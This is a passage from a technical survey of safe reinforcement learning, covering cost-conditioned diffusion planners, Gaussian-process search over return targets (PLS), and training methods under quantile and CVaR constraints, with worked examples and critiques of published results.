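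Later planners also condition on costs of *at most* b. *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the constrained decision transformer, which is conditioned on a cost equal to b and the highest reward attainable at that cost, so its user has to find that reward for every budget. The data also cover an upper limit far better than an exact cost. In the two-action example, 95% of recorded episodes cost at most 25 and none cost exactly 25. Conditioning on an upper limit still selects episodes that met it by luck, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

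The planner uses classifier-free guidance for cost, meaning that the denoising network takes the cost condition as an input. For reward, it uses classifier guidance, in which a separate model predicts the return of a partly denoised plan and the planner adjusts the plan to raise that prediction. The constraint applies to each generated trajectory, so control over real episodes again depends on nearly deterministic transitions.

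Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use classifier-free guidance for cost and classifier guidance for reward, in a planner called Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion. They found that when models were trained to predict the cost of noisy plans, the predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost, which is a reason not to rely on classifier guidance for safety. When they swapped the two techniques, the planner violated the constraint on all the tasks they chose for the comparison.

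Reward guidance can still raise the cost, because the recorded episodes with the highest rewards often have high costs too. To reduce this effect, the designer penalizes early costs in the labels used to train the reward model. If a trajectory incurs any cost in its first few steps, which the agent will carry out before it can replan, the designer subtracts enough from its reward label to rank it below every trajectory without early costs. Chen and colleagues show with a first-order approximation that this lowers the cost of the generated plans if avoiding early costs also tends to reduce total cost.

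On simulated driving tasks, increasing reward guidance raised the cost much less when cost conditioning was strong. With weak cost conditioning, an eightfold increase in reward guidance raised the average cost from 14% of the limit to 184%. With the strongest cost conditioning, the same increase raised it from 11% to 21%.

Chen and colleagues compared eight methods on 38 tasks from a public collection of recorded episodes, all with a cost limit of 10. Their planner met the constraint on 36 tasks, compared with 16 for the constrained decision transformer and 15 for TREBI. On 21 tasks, it also had the highest reward among the methods that met the constraint. In a separate test, they changed the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode, and the planner kept its cost below the current limit without retraining.

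These results describe average costs. The planner's target distribution excludes every trajectory above the limit, but the paper's formal constraint is on expected cost, and a method passed a task if its mean cost was within the limit. Each mean covers 20 episodes from each of three training runs. On one task, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the planner passed with a mean cost of 9.8, but a large share of its episodes could have had costs above 10. Even if all 20 episodes of one trained planner had been within the limit, the 95% upper bound on its probability of exceeding the limit would be 13.9%.

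## Searching for safe targets at deployment

A return-conditioned policy can miss its cost target and still be useful if its misses follow a pattern. If a request for a cost of 20 leads to an average cost of 45, a request for 8 might lead to 18. In the second half of their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), Wachi and colleagues look for targets that produce safe behavior. They train a constrained decision transformer on recorded episodes, freeze it, and then search over only two numbers, the reward target R and the cost target G. They want the pair z = (R, G) with the highest average reward, J_r(z), among those whose average cost, J_g(z), is at most b.

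Every trial uses real episodes and a bad one can do harm, so the search needs a prediction of J_g(z) before it tries z.

### Predicting a value and its uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The designer chooses a prior mean and a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. PLS uses the kernel

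k(z, z′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the two targets, ℓ is a length-scale and s is the standard deviation before any tests. Suppose the prior mean is zero and one test at z₁ gives a result y with noise variance ν². The prediction at any other target then has mean and variance

μ(z) = k(z, z₁) y / (s² + ν²), σ²(z) = s² − k(z, z₁)² / (s² + ν²).

Close to z₁, the prediction moves towards the result y and the uncertainty falls. Several length-scales away, the prediction is back at zero and the uncertainty is back at s. With more tests, vectors and matrices replace the single numbers.

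A prior mean of zero, which Wachi and colleagues' update formula also uses, makes untested targets look harmless, so only the uncertainty keeps the search away from them. The PLS experiments set s to 1 for costs, so whether that uncertainty is enough depends on the units. If costs are measured as multiples of the limit, a margin of five standard deviations reaches five times the limit at an untested target. With raw costs and a limit of 20, the same margin would reach only 5, and every untested target would look safe.

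### Why the gap resembles a Gaussian process

In the theorem on target accuracy, the gap between actual and target returns is a bias plus a random term, (H²/√n) F(z), where F is a random draw from a Gaussian process. The randomness comes from the training data, since a different set of n episodes would give slightly different network parameters. For large n, the error in those parameters is approximately Gaussian, with a size proportional to 1/√n. A small parameter error changes the average return at z by roughly the error times the slope of that return with respect to the parameters. Every target shares the same parameter error, so the errors in their returns are jointly Gaussian, and targets with similar slopes have similar errors.

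This justifies using a Gaussian process, but not the particular one in PLS. The theorem's kernel depends on those slopes and on the curvature of the training loss, whereas Wachi and colleagues set their length-scales by hand. They also model reward and cost separately, although the theorem allows the two errors to be correlated. The proof requires a single best set of parameters, which a large network may have only if the designer adds a small penalty to the loss. The random term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the bias need not. With plenty of data, the Gaussian process may therefore mostly be fitting the bias, and the reason for using it is then the usual one, that average cost changes smoothly with the target.

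### The search, step by step

PLS follows the two-stage approach of *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which enlarges a set of safe settings and then optimises within it. The designer supplies a finite list of candidate targets, a starting target that meets the limit, and a smoothness constant L such that moving the target by a distance d changes the average cost by at most L × d.

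1. Run a batch of episodes at the current target, and record the mean reward and mean cost.
2. Update both Gaussian processes. The cost interval for each candidate is μ ± ασ, cut down to its overlap with earlier intervals. Call its ends ℓ(z) and u(z).
3. Add a candidate z′ to the safe set if some target z in the set satisfies u(z) + L d(z, z′) ≤ b.
4. Among the safe targets that might enlarge the set, test the one with the widest interval. A target might enlarge the set if ℓ(z) + L d(z, z′) ≤ b for some z′ outside it. (The PLS paper has a minus sign here, which would let every safe target qualify.)
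5. Once the widest of these intervals is below a set tolerance, switch to testing the safe target with the highest upper bound on reward.

For example, if the limit is 20, L is 2 and the starting target has an upper bound of 12, every candidate within 4 of that target joins the safe set. If further tests reduce the upper bound to 10, the distance grows to 5.

The multiplier α has to make all the intervals hold at once. For |Z| candidates, iteration j and an allowed failure probability Δ, it is

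α = √(2 ln(|Z| j² π² / 6Δ)),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. With 100 candidates, the tenth iteration and Δ = 0.05, this gives √(2 ln 328,987) ≈ 5.04 standard deviations. The formula comes from adding up failure probabilities. A Gaussian value lies more than α standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−α²/2), which here is 6Δ/(|Z| j² π²), or three in a million. Summed over all candidates and all iterations, these probabilities come to Δ. Caution costs little in the multiplier itself, which rises only to 5.88 with 10,000 candidates.

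The margin can still be large. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 10, the mean of 20 episodes has a standard error of 2.2 and the margin is about 11, so a target would need a mean cost below 9 to pass a limit of 20. After ten batches of 20 episodes at the same target, the margin is 3.6 and a mean of 16 would pass.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every target that PLS tests has an average cost within the limit. The proof is short. If all the intervals hold, then for any z′ that joins the set because of z,

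J_g(z′) ≤ J_g(z) + L d(z, z′) ≤ u(z) + L d(z, z′) ≤ b.

The near-optimality theorem says that N evaluations in the reward stage find a target within E of the best average reward once

4 √(C ξ ln(|Z| π² N² / 6Δ) / N) ≤ E.

Here ξ measures how much N tests can reveal about the reward function, and C = 1/ln(1 + ν⁻²). The bound is loose. If ξ is 10 and both ν and s are 1, then 1,000 evaluations of 100 candidates guarantee only an error below 2.2 prior standard deviations. The proof bounds the average shortfall over the tested targets, so at least one of them must meet the bound, but PLS keeps the last one for long-term use, and that one may not meet it. "Best" means best among the targets that the search can reach through safe ones, so it excludes any better target cut off by an unsafe region. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the best target may not give the best possible policy.

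### Nine simulated robots

Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six methods that learn only from recorded data, using the same nine robot tasks and cost limit of 20 as before, with five runs per method. PLS used 20 episodes per evaluation. In the table, costs are multiples of the limit, and rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest reward in the recorded episodes and 1 is the highest. CDT is the constrained decision transformer with its usual targets, which are the highest recorded reward and a cost equal to the limit.

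| Task | CDT cost | PLS cost | CDT reward | PLS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Ant-Circle | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Car-Circle | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Drone-Run | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Drone-Circle | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
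| Hopper-Velocity | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

PLS was the only method with a mean cost within the limit on all nine tasks. On seven of them it also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit, and on the other two its reward was 0.01 lower than CDT's. Better targets made the policy safer on Ant-Circle and Drone-Circle with a small loss of reward, and on Hopper they increased reward by letting the cost rise closer to the limit. The next safest method, CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, exceeded the limit on one task, but its reward was below 0.25 on eight.

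With a limit of 40, PLS used the same trained networks with new targets and again met the limit on every task. CDT exceeded the limit only on Ant-Run, by 10%.

The comparison gives PLS an advantage, since it could run test episodes and the other methods could not. A fairer comparison would be with a CDT whose user adjusts the targets by hand over the same number of episodes. The results are also means over runs. On Drone-Run, the PLS cost had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so a single run could have exceeded the limit.

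### Where the guarantee can fail

The safety theorem covers only the average cost, not the share of episodes whose cost exceeds b, and it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

Wachi and colleagues consider the safe starting target a mild requirement, because a user can request a low reward and a low cost. For each task in their experiments, they set a starting range with cost targets from 0 to 5. But a low request does not always produce a low cost. Suppose the bad outcome of action A in the earlier example costs 400 instead of 100. Action A then costs 40 on average, which is above the limit of 25. The policy still picks A every time if the user requests a cost of 0, but picks B, which is safe, if the user requests 10.

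The smoothness constant, L, is also a problem because designers typically don't know it, and a worst-case value is usually so large that the safe set cannot grow, according to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024). The PLS experiments set L to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that all targets have the same average cost, so one safe target would make every candidate safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) offers a more sensible alternative that doesn't use the constant and admits a target only if its own upper bound is within the limit. The safety proof still holds because the intervals cover every candidate, but safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

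The formula for α assumes that J_g is a random draw from a Gaussian process with exactly the chosen kernel. Other guarantees treat the function as fixed and require a bound on its norm, which measures how rough it is relative to the kernel. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that this bound is very difficult to derive from practical knowledge, and that existing programs use a fixed multiplier such as 2 instead. With that multiplier and the correct kernel, the intervals failed to cover the whole true function in 27% of simulated datasets, and SafeOpt, the 2015 method that the two-stage approach developed from, tested unsafe settings in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. A multiplier near 5 is much more cautious, but the intervals can still be too narrow if the length-scale is so long that σ is close to zero at untested settings. PLS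 ran a few deployments above the limit during its search, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to the probabilistic guarantee and the difficulty of building accurate Gaussian processes.

Gaussian noise with the same variance at every target is the least plausible assumption for safety costs. A target might lead to a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes and no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 30, above the limit of 20, but a batch of 20 episodes has a 54% chance of containing no cost. The true standard deviation of a batch mean is 38. If the designer has set it at 2, a single batch with no cost puts the upper bound near 10 and the target passes.

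Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, replace the Gaussian assumption with simulated noise. At each iteration they draw enough noise samples that the largest is very likely to exceed most future errors, and widen the intervals accordingly. Their search stayed safe in a synthetic example with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, where the standard intervals led to violations. The standard method had a noise setting of 0.00001, so the example tests a badly wrong noise level as much as heavy tails. The designer must also be able to sample from the noise distribution, which is uncertain when violations are rare. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe another method that relies only on a known smoothness constant and a bound on the noise.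 For the target above, a batch mean can be off by hundreds, so a valid noise bound would rule out nearly every candidate.

### Searching under a probability or tail limit

PLS could search under a chance constraint with few changes to the algorithm. The designer would record the share of episodes with cost above b instead of the mean cost, and require its upper bound to be at most δ. The argument for a Gaussian process still partly applies, because the exceedance probability also changes smoothly with the network's parameters. But the user has not requested any particular probability, so the theorem no longer gives the value to expect at each target.

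The noise model would have to change because the data are now counts of violations. A common choice is a Gaussian process for the log-odds of a violation, with a binomial distribution for the counts. The search would also need many more episodes. With the three-in-a-million allowance from the tenth iteration, showing that one target has a risk below 5% takes 248 episodes without a violation, which requires 13 batches of 20, unless results from neighbouring targets reduce the number needed.

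For a CVaR limit, PLS could fix the threshold s in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and treat s + max(G − s, 0)/δ as the cost. CVaR is the minimum of this cost's average across all choices of s, so any target that kept the average within b at the fixed s would meet the limit. The new cost would be noisier than G because dividing by δ magnifies any excess over s. With s = 10 and δ = 0.1, an episode that costs 30 counts as 210.

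Related methods control other probabilities. *SafeAPT* (2022) calculates a violation probability for each candidate robot policy from the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process. If the Gaussian process models a policy's average score, this probability approaches 0 or 1 as more tests are run. For action A in its original form, it would approach 0 even though one episode in ten exceeds the limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) lets the designer set a violation rate, but this rate is the fraction of tested settings that break the constraint, not the fraction of episodes that break it under one setting.

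Methods for quantiles and CVaR come closer. They model the outcome as f(x, w), where x is the design and w is an environmental condition that varies after deployment. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) optimises a quantile over w, and *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) minimises CVaR. Raising the cost under any condition cannot lower CVaR, so computing CVaR from the upper bounds on cost gives an upper bound on CVaR. For example, suppose the floor is wet 10% of the time, and the model bounds a target's cost between 60 and 100 on a wet floor and between 0 and 5 on a dry one. The target's CVaR 0.2 is then between 30 and 52.5.

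A model with the wrong kernel can miss the tail entirely. In an illustration by Margraf and colleagues, high costs occur only in a narrow range of conditions. Using a length-scale of 3.0 instead of 0.04 smoothed out those high costs and led to a recommendation of one of the worst designs. Their algorithm keeps several candidate kernels, discards those that conflict with the results, and chooses the design with the lowest worst-case CVaR among the rest. Its guarantee holds only if one of the candidate kernels is correct.

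To use this approach in PLS, a designer would admit a target only if the CVaR of its upper bounds were within b. Margraf and colleagues set no such limit during the search, so their algorithm can test dangerous designs. It also chooses the condition for each test, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a real robot. The algorithm treats any variation that w does not explain as measurement noise. If the robot sometimes falls on a dry floor for no recorded reason, the calculated CVaR includes the effect of those falls on the average but not their severity.

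## Training under a probability or tail constraint

A search over targets can only select behaviours the frozen policy already produces. If none of them is safe enough, the designer has to train the policy itself to meet the safety requirement. Most methods below do this in a simulator, because the policy may exceed the cost limit many times before it learns to stay within it.

### The training loop

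A typical method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate a risk measure ρ, such as the exceedance probability, a quantile or CVaR.
3. Compare ρ with its limit and adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how much weight the risk carries in training: λ ← max(0, λ + η(ρ − limit)), where η is a step size.
4. Change the policy to increase E[R] − λρ.

The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once there is room to spare. In the two-action example, action A costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and action B always costs 10. Suppose A earns one more unit of reward than B, the policy picks A with probability p, and the exceedance probability may be at most 5%. The policy then maximises

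p − λ(0.1p − 0.05).

A is always the best choice when λ is below 10, and B is when λ is above 10. The right answer, p = 0.5, is optimal only at λ = 10, where it ties with every other p. The loop therefore tends to swing between A and B. Small policy updates reduce the swings, but the last policy can still violate the limit, so the designer should test it before using it.

### The gradient of a quantile

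Step 4 needs the gradient of the risk measure, meaning how it changes with the policy's adjustable parameters, θ. For an average, the standard policy gradient is

∇E[R] = E[R S], where S = Σ ∇ log π(a | x), summed over the steps of the episode.

S is the direction in parameter space that makes the episode's actions more likely. The formula holds because only the action probabilities depend on the policy, the same fact that makes importance weights work. It applies to any function of a whole episode, including one that equals 1 when the cost is at most g and 0 otherwise. Hence

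∇F(g) = E[1{G ≤ g} S].

A quantile is not the average of any fixed function of an episode, so it takes one more step. For a smooth distribution, the quantile q at level 1 − δ satisfies F(q) = 1 − δ whatever the parameters are. Changing θ changes F and also moves q, and the two effects must cancel:

∇F(q) + f(q) ∇q = 0, so ∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q).

Since S averages zero, the gradient of the quantile q can also be written as ∇q = E[1{G > q} S] / f(q). Training lowers the quantile by making the actions in the worst episodes, those with G > q, less likely.

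Suppose one action has an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 10, and a second has one with a mean of 20. If the policy always picks the first, the 0.9-quantile of the cost is 23.0 and the density there is 0.01. Shifting probability to the second action initially lowers F(23.0) by 0.216 per unit of probability. Dividing by the density shows that the quantile rises at a rate of 21.6, so increasing the second action's probability from 0 to 0.01 adds about 0.22 to the quantile.

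The density is hard to estimate in the tail, where it is small and there are few episodes, and it does not exist when costs are concentrated on a few values. In the mixture of A and B, the 0.95-quantile is 10 for every p up to 0.5 and 100 for every p above it, so its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and cannot guide training. The exceedance probability is 0.1p, so its gradient is 0.1 throughout. The formula for this gradient, E[1{G > b} S], does not include the density because the threshold b is fixed.

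### Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization

Multiplying S by the outcome of a whole episode gives every action in that episode the same credit or blame, which makes the gradient noisy. For an average cost, algorithms reduce this noise by comparing the predicted future cost before and after each step. A quantile splits into steps less easily because the quantile of a mixture is not the average of its components' quantiles. Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), a 2022 algorithm by Jung and colleagues, uses a weight to restore a step-by-step form.

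Let q(x) be the quantile, at level 1 − δ, of the cost still to come from state x. After a step with cost g, the total stays within q(x) if the remaining cost is at most k = (q(x) − g)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. The average of F(k | x′) over the possible next states x′ is therefore 1 − δ. But F(q(x′) | x′) is also 1 − δ, by definition, so the difference between the two averages zero. If F is nearly straight between k and q(x′), that difference is about f(k | x′) × (k − q(x′)), and rearranging gives

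q(x) ≈ E[w (g + γ q(x′))], with w = f(k | x′) / (γ f(q(x) | x)).

The weight w is a ratio of densities, and its mean is 1. The weight is large for steps after which the total is especially likely to land at the quantile.

For example, suppose a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, with no immediate cost and no discounting. The remaining cost is spread evenly between 0 and 30 after the first action, and between 20 and 30 after the second. The two 0.9-quantiles are 27 and 29, and their plain average is 28. The densities are 1/30 and 1/10, so the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and the recursion gives the correct value, 28.5. The recursion is less accurate when F is curved. If the remaining costs were exponential with means of 10 and 20, it would give 40.2, while the true quantile is 35.3.

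Jung and colleagues bound the error in terms of this curvature. If the average slope of F near the quantile differs from the density by about 1%, and the relevant gaps between quantiles are at most 10, the error is about 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can add up to about 10 over an episode, or two-thirds of a cost limit of 15.

The next move is to turn the weight into an added cost:

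g̃ = (w − 1)(g + γ q(x′)).

In the example, the added cost is −13.5 for the first action and 14.5 for the second. Its average, 0.5, is the gap between the plain average of 28 and the true quantile. The quantile is approximately the expected sum of the real and added costs, so the ordinary step-by-step policy gradient applies. The added cost depends on the policy, but QCPO computes it from the previous policy and holds it fixed during each update. Holding it fixed is reasonable because QCPO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last.

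The theorems assume deterministic dynamics, so the state and action fix the next state. The added cost then depends only on the state and action, and all the variation in cost after the start comes from the policy's random choices. This excludes action A, whose cost is random. The assumption looks stronger than necessary, since the same sum works if the added cost also depends on the next state. However, the published proofs do not cover that case.

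In the robot tests described earlier, QCPO stayed near the allowed violation rate in all three environments, while WCSAC kept to it only in the simplest. PPO with a multiplier on the average cost kept that average near the limit of 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the limit. QCPO also earned more reward than WCSAC in the simplest environment, where the comparison is fair, because it used more of the permitted risk.

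New goals appeared at random places in the two harder environments, so the deterministic assumption did not hold there. QCPO's success suggests that the loop can work with a rough gradient. If the gradient points in about the right direction but is the wrong size, the multiplier can compensate.

### Keeping only the direction

Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea by dropping the density. Since f(q) is positive, −∇F(q) points in the same direction as ∇q. Their algorithm, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), keeps a running estimate of the quantile from recent batches and uses −∇F(q) in place of ∇q, so it needs neither a Weibull fit nor an added cost. When the quantile is at the limit, −∇F(q) is also the gradient of the exceedance probability. Away from the limit, a moving threshold has an advantage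 over a fixed one, because about a fraction δ of the episodes always lies above it, so there are always examples for estimating the gradient.

A drawback is that the effective weight on safety changes whenever the density does. Li and colleagues also found that the multiplier λ climbs too high early in training and takes a long time to come down, which makes the policy too cautious in the meantime. Suppose the limit is 15 and an untrained policy has a quantile of 60. Each update then raises λ by 45η. Once the policy is safe, an update can lower λ by at most 15η, even if the quantile is zero.

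The "tilted" update corrects for this by using different step sizes for raising and lowering λ, based on the share of recent quantile estimates below the limit. With a smoothing constant of 0.1 and every recent estimate above the limit, the step size is about 0.09 for raising λ and 1 for lowering it. As more estimates fall below the limit, the step size for raising λ grows and the one for lowering it shrinks.

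Equation 8 of the paper has a sign error. F(q) is the probability of a cost at or below q, so its gradient is +E[1{G ≤ q} S], as derived above, but the paper prints a minus sign. The error carries over to equations 11 and 16, which subtract λ from every episode with a cost at or below the quantile and so would penalise the best 95% of episodes, not the worst 5%. They should subtract λ from the episodes above the quantile. The policy update rule also adds the gradient of a loss instead of subtracting it, but this does not correct the error, because it reverses the sign of the reward too. The trained policies ended up near their chosen violation rates, so the experiments probably used the correct sign.

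Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO in the same kinds of environment, using the same limit of 15 but five seeds instead of ten.

| Environment and allowed violation rate | QCPO violation rate | TQPO violation rate | QCPO reward | TQPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, 10% | 8% | 11% | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Fixed obstacles, 5% | 3% | 5% | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Random goals, 10% | 9% | 10% | 10.0 | 14.4 |
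| Random goals, 5% | 3% | 6% | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Moving obstacles, 10% | 8% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Moving obstacles, 5% | 6% | 7% | −1.43 | −0.66 |

TQPO earned more reward than QCPO in all six rows, but its mean violation rate was one or two percentage points above the allowed rate in three of them, so the paper's statement that TQPO fully meets the safety requirements is too strong. QCPO's violation rate was above the allowed rate in one row and below it in the other five.

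Two changes contributed to the gain. With fixed obstacles and a 5% allowance, TQPO earned 10.3 without the tilted update, compared with 2.1 for QCPO. Li and colleagues credit this part of the improvement, which was most of it, to the new quantile gradient. With random goals, TQPO earned 5.3 without the tilted update, and the update supplied most of the remaining gain. Runs with fixed step sizes of 0.2 and 0.8 earned nearly as much reward as runs with adaptive ones, but had violation rates of 8%.

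### Training on CVaR from whole episodes or from critics

CVaR is easier to differentiate than a quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula defines it as a minimum over a trial threshold s, and at the minimum a small change in s has no effect. The designer can therefore treat s as fixed:

∇CVaR δ = E[max(G − s, 0) S] / δ.

The CVaR gradient contains no density. For the mixture of A and B, CVaR 0.1 is 10 + 90p, so its gradient with respect to p is 90 for every p below 1, even though the 0.9-quantile stays at 10 and has a gradient of zero.

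Chow and colleagues train this way on complete episodes, adjusting s, the policy and the multiplier together. Jung and colleagues note that the method is simple to compute but inefficient, because each update uses many episodes. With δ = 0.1, only about ten episodes in a batch of 100 contribute to the cost gradient.

WCSAC uses a distributional critic instead. For each state and action, it estimates the CVaR of the future cost, and the policy maximises predicted reward minus λ times that CVaR. The method can learn from individual steps and reuse data from earlier policies. But its objective averages the CVaRs of separate states, and limiting that average is a weaker constraint than limiting the CVaR over all episodes. Suppose one episode in ten starts in a cluttered room, where the cost is 100 half the time, and all other episodes cost nothing. CVaR 0.1 is 100 for the cluttered room and 0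 elsewhere, an average of 10. Over all episodes, the worst 10% include the 5% that cost 100, so the true CVaR 0.1 is 50. With a limit of 25, the policy satisfies the constraint on the average but violates the one on the true CVaR. The CVaR of a mixture is never below the average of the separate CVaRs, so averaging can only underestimate the risk. The method of Keswani and colleagues avoids this error in the multiplier update by using the costs of real episodes.

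Caution can also stop an agent from finding the safe solution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this in a maze with two routes and a cost limit of 5. The short route usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which satisfies an expected-cost constraint, but its CVaR 0.05 is 20. An algorithm that constrained the average took the short route in every run. WCSAC found the long route in only six of ten runs, and in some of the others it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think that WCSAC's critics overestimated the cost of the long route, so the agent never explored far enough to correct that estimate.

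Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), adds a second policy that only collects data:

1. Train several critics for reward and several for cost, so that their disagreement indicates how uncertain the estimates are.
2. Form an optimistic reward estimate, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
3. Form an optimistic cost estimate by lowering each predicted quantile in the same way, then average the upper quantiles to get a CVaR.
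4. Shift the trained policy's preferred action a limited distance in the direction that improves optimistic reward minus weighted optimistic CVaR. The weight on cost rises when the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The cost estimate is optimistic about what the critics do not know, but it still averages the bad outcomes that they predict. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs. When the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, ORAC succeeded in 80% of runs and WCSAC in 30%. (Both agents had some help, a small bonus reward in one corner of the maze to encourage them to explore the long route.)

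The benefit was smaller in more complex tasks. In two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm on CVaR 0.5 and CVaR 0.25.

| Task and constraint | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC CVaR | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, CVaR 0.5 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Reaching goals, CVaR 0.25 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Pressing buttons, CVaR 0.5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
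| Pressing buttons, CVaR 0.25 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 |

The reward differences are all smaller than the variation between the ten runs, and both algorithms exceeded the limit on the hardest setting. ORAC did better than WCSAC in a simulation of a building's energy supply, where rare power cuts made it hard to keep rooms at the right temperature, scoring −1,299 against −1,418. Both kept CVaR 0.05 at about 700, within the limit of 720. Neither algorithm guarantees safety during training, and ORAC deliberately tries actions whose costs are uncertain.

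### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Adding the remaining budget to the state lets a policy react to past costs and turns tail constraints into ordinary reinforcement learning problems. For a fixed threshold s, an episode contributes s + max(G − s, 0)/δ to CVaR. This contribution depends on past costs only through s minus the cost so far. If the state includes this difference, the designer can add the excess over s as a single cost at the end of the episode, train with a standard algorithm, and then try other values of s.

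The budget can also replace the Lagrange multiplier. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) does this with reachability, an idea from control theory that involves first identifying the states from which an agent can still stay safe. The method learns from recorded data. It first trains a cost critic, without regard to reward, to estimate Q(x, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a. The agent then learns to maximise reward using only actions for which Q(x, a) is at most the budget m. Because the cost critic does not depend on the reward-maximising policy, the two do not conflict during training.

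In a deterministic environment, the method subtracts each cost from the budget and so keeps the total within it. Chance breaks this scheme. With a budget of 25, the agent may pick A, which has an expected cost of 10. Suppose that in one case in ten A leads to a state where a further cost of 100 is unavoidable. The remaining budget is still 25, so no action is permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently:

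m′ = V(x′) + (m − Q(x, a)) / γ,

where V(x′) is the lowest achievable expected cost from the next state. Without discounting, the budget after A becomes 100 + 15 = 115 in the bad case and 0 + 15 = 15 in the good one. The average is still 25, and the agent always has a permitted action. But a budget that grows to 115 after bad luck is no longer a limit on the cost of the episode. The theorem accordingly guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the original limit.

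The method limits average cost well. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on a public collection of 38 tasks, with three cost limits, three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes for each result. Its mean cost was 57% of the limit on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, 67% on a second set of robot tasks and 81% on driving tasks, compared with 106%, 104% and 80% for the constrained decision transformer. Its reward was much higher than the transformer's on driving (0.69 compared with 0.42) but lower on both sets of robot tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be dangerous. In simulated voyages, the policy succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the next best method, and came too close to other ships slightly less often than the recorded crews had.

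### Limiting the chance of ever being unsafe

Mestres and colleagues can directly constrain the probability that a robot enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode, but they found that doing so tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. In their experiments they used a cumulative cost that implies the same requirement. In an episode of H steps, the cost is

1 − δ/H for an unsafe step, and −δ/H for a safe one.

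The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If its expected value is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of ever being unsafe is also at most δ.

Every unsafe step now produces a signal, but the constraint can be much stricter than intended, as can any limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The version used in training also assigns a slightly higher cost to safe steps near the boundary than to those far from it, so that the policy receives a signal before it becomes unsafe.

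Discounting weakens the guarantee. The bound on the probability rises from δ to

δ × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^(−(H−1))) / H.

The humanoid's episodes lasted 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 actions per second). With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6.5% for a discount factor of 0.999 and 150% for 0.99, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The designer can restore the original bound by choosing a smaller δ, but this makes the constraint even stricter.

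Their algorithm, called RSGF-RL, has no Lagrange multiplier. Let V be the average of the new cost, so that V ≤ 0 is safe. At each update, the algorithm looks for the change ξ in the parameters that is closest to the direction of greatest reward improvement and satisfies

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. A policy with room to spare may let V rise a little, a policy at the boundary may not, and an unsafe policy has to reduce V. If no change qualifies, the algorithm simply moves in the direction that lowers V.

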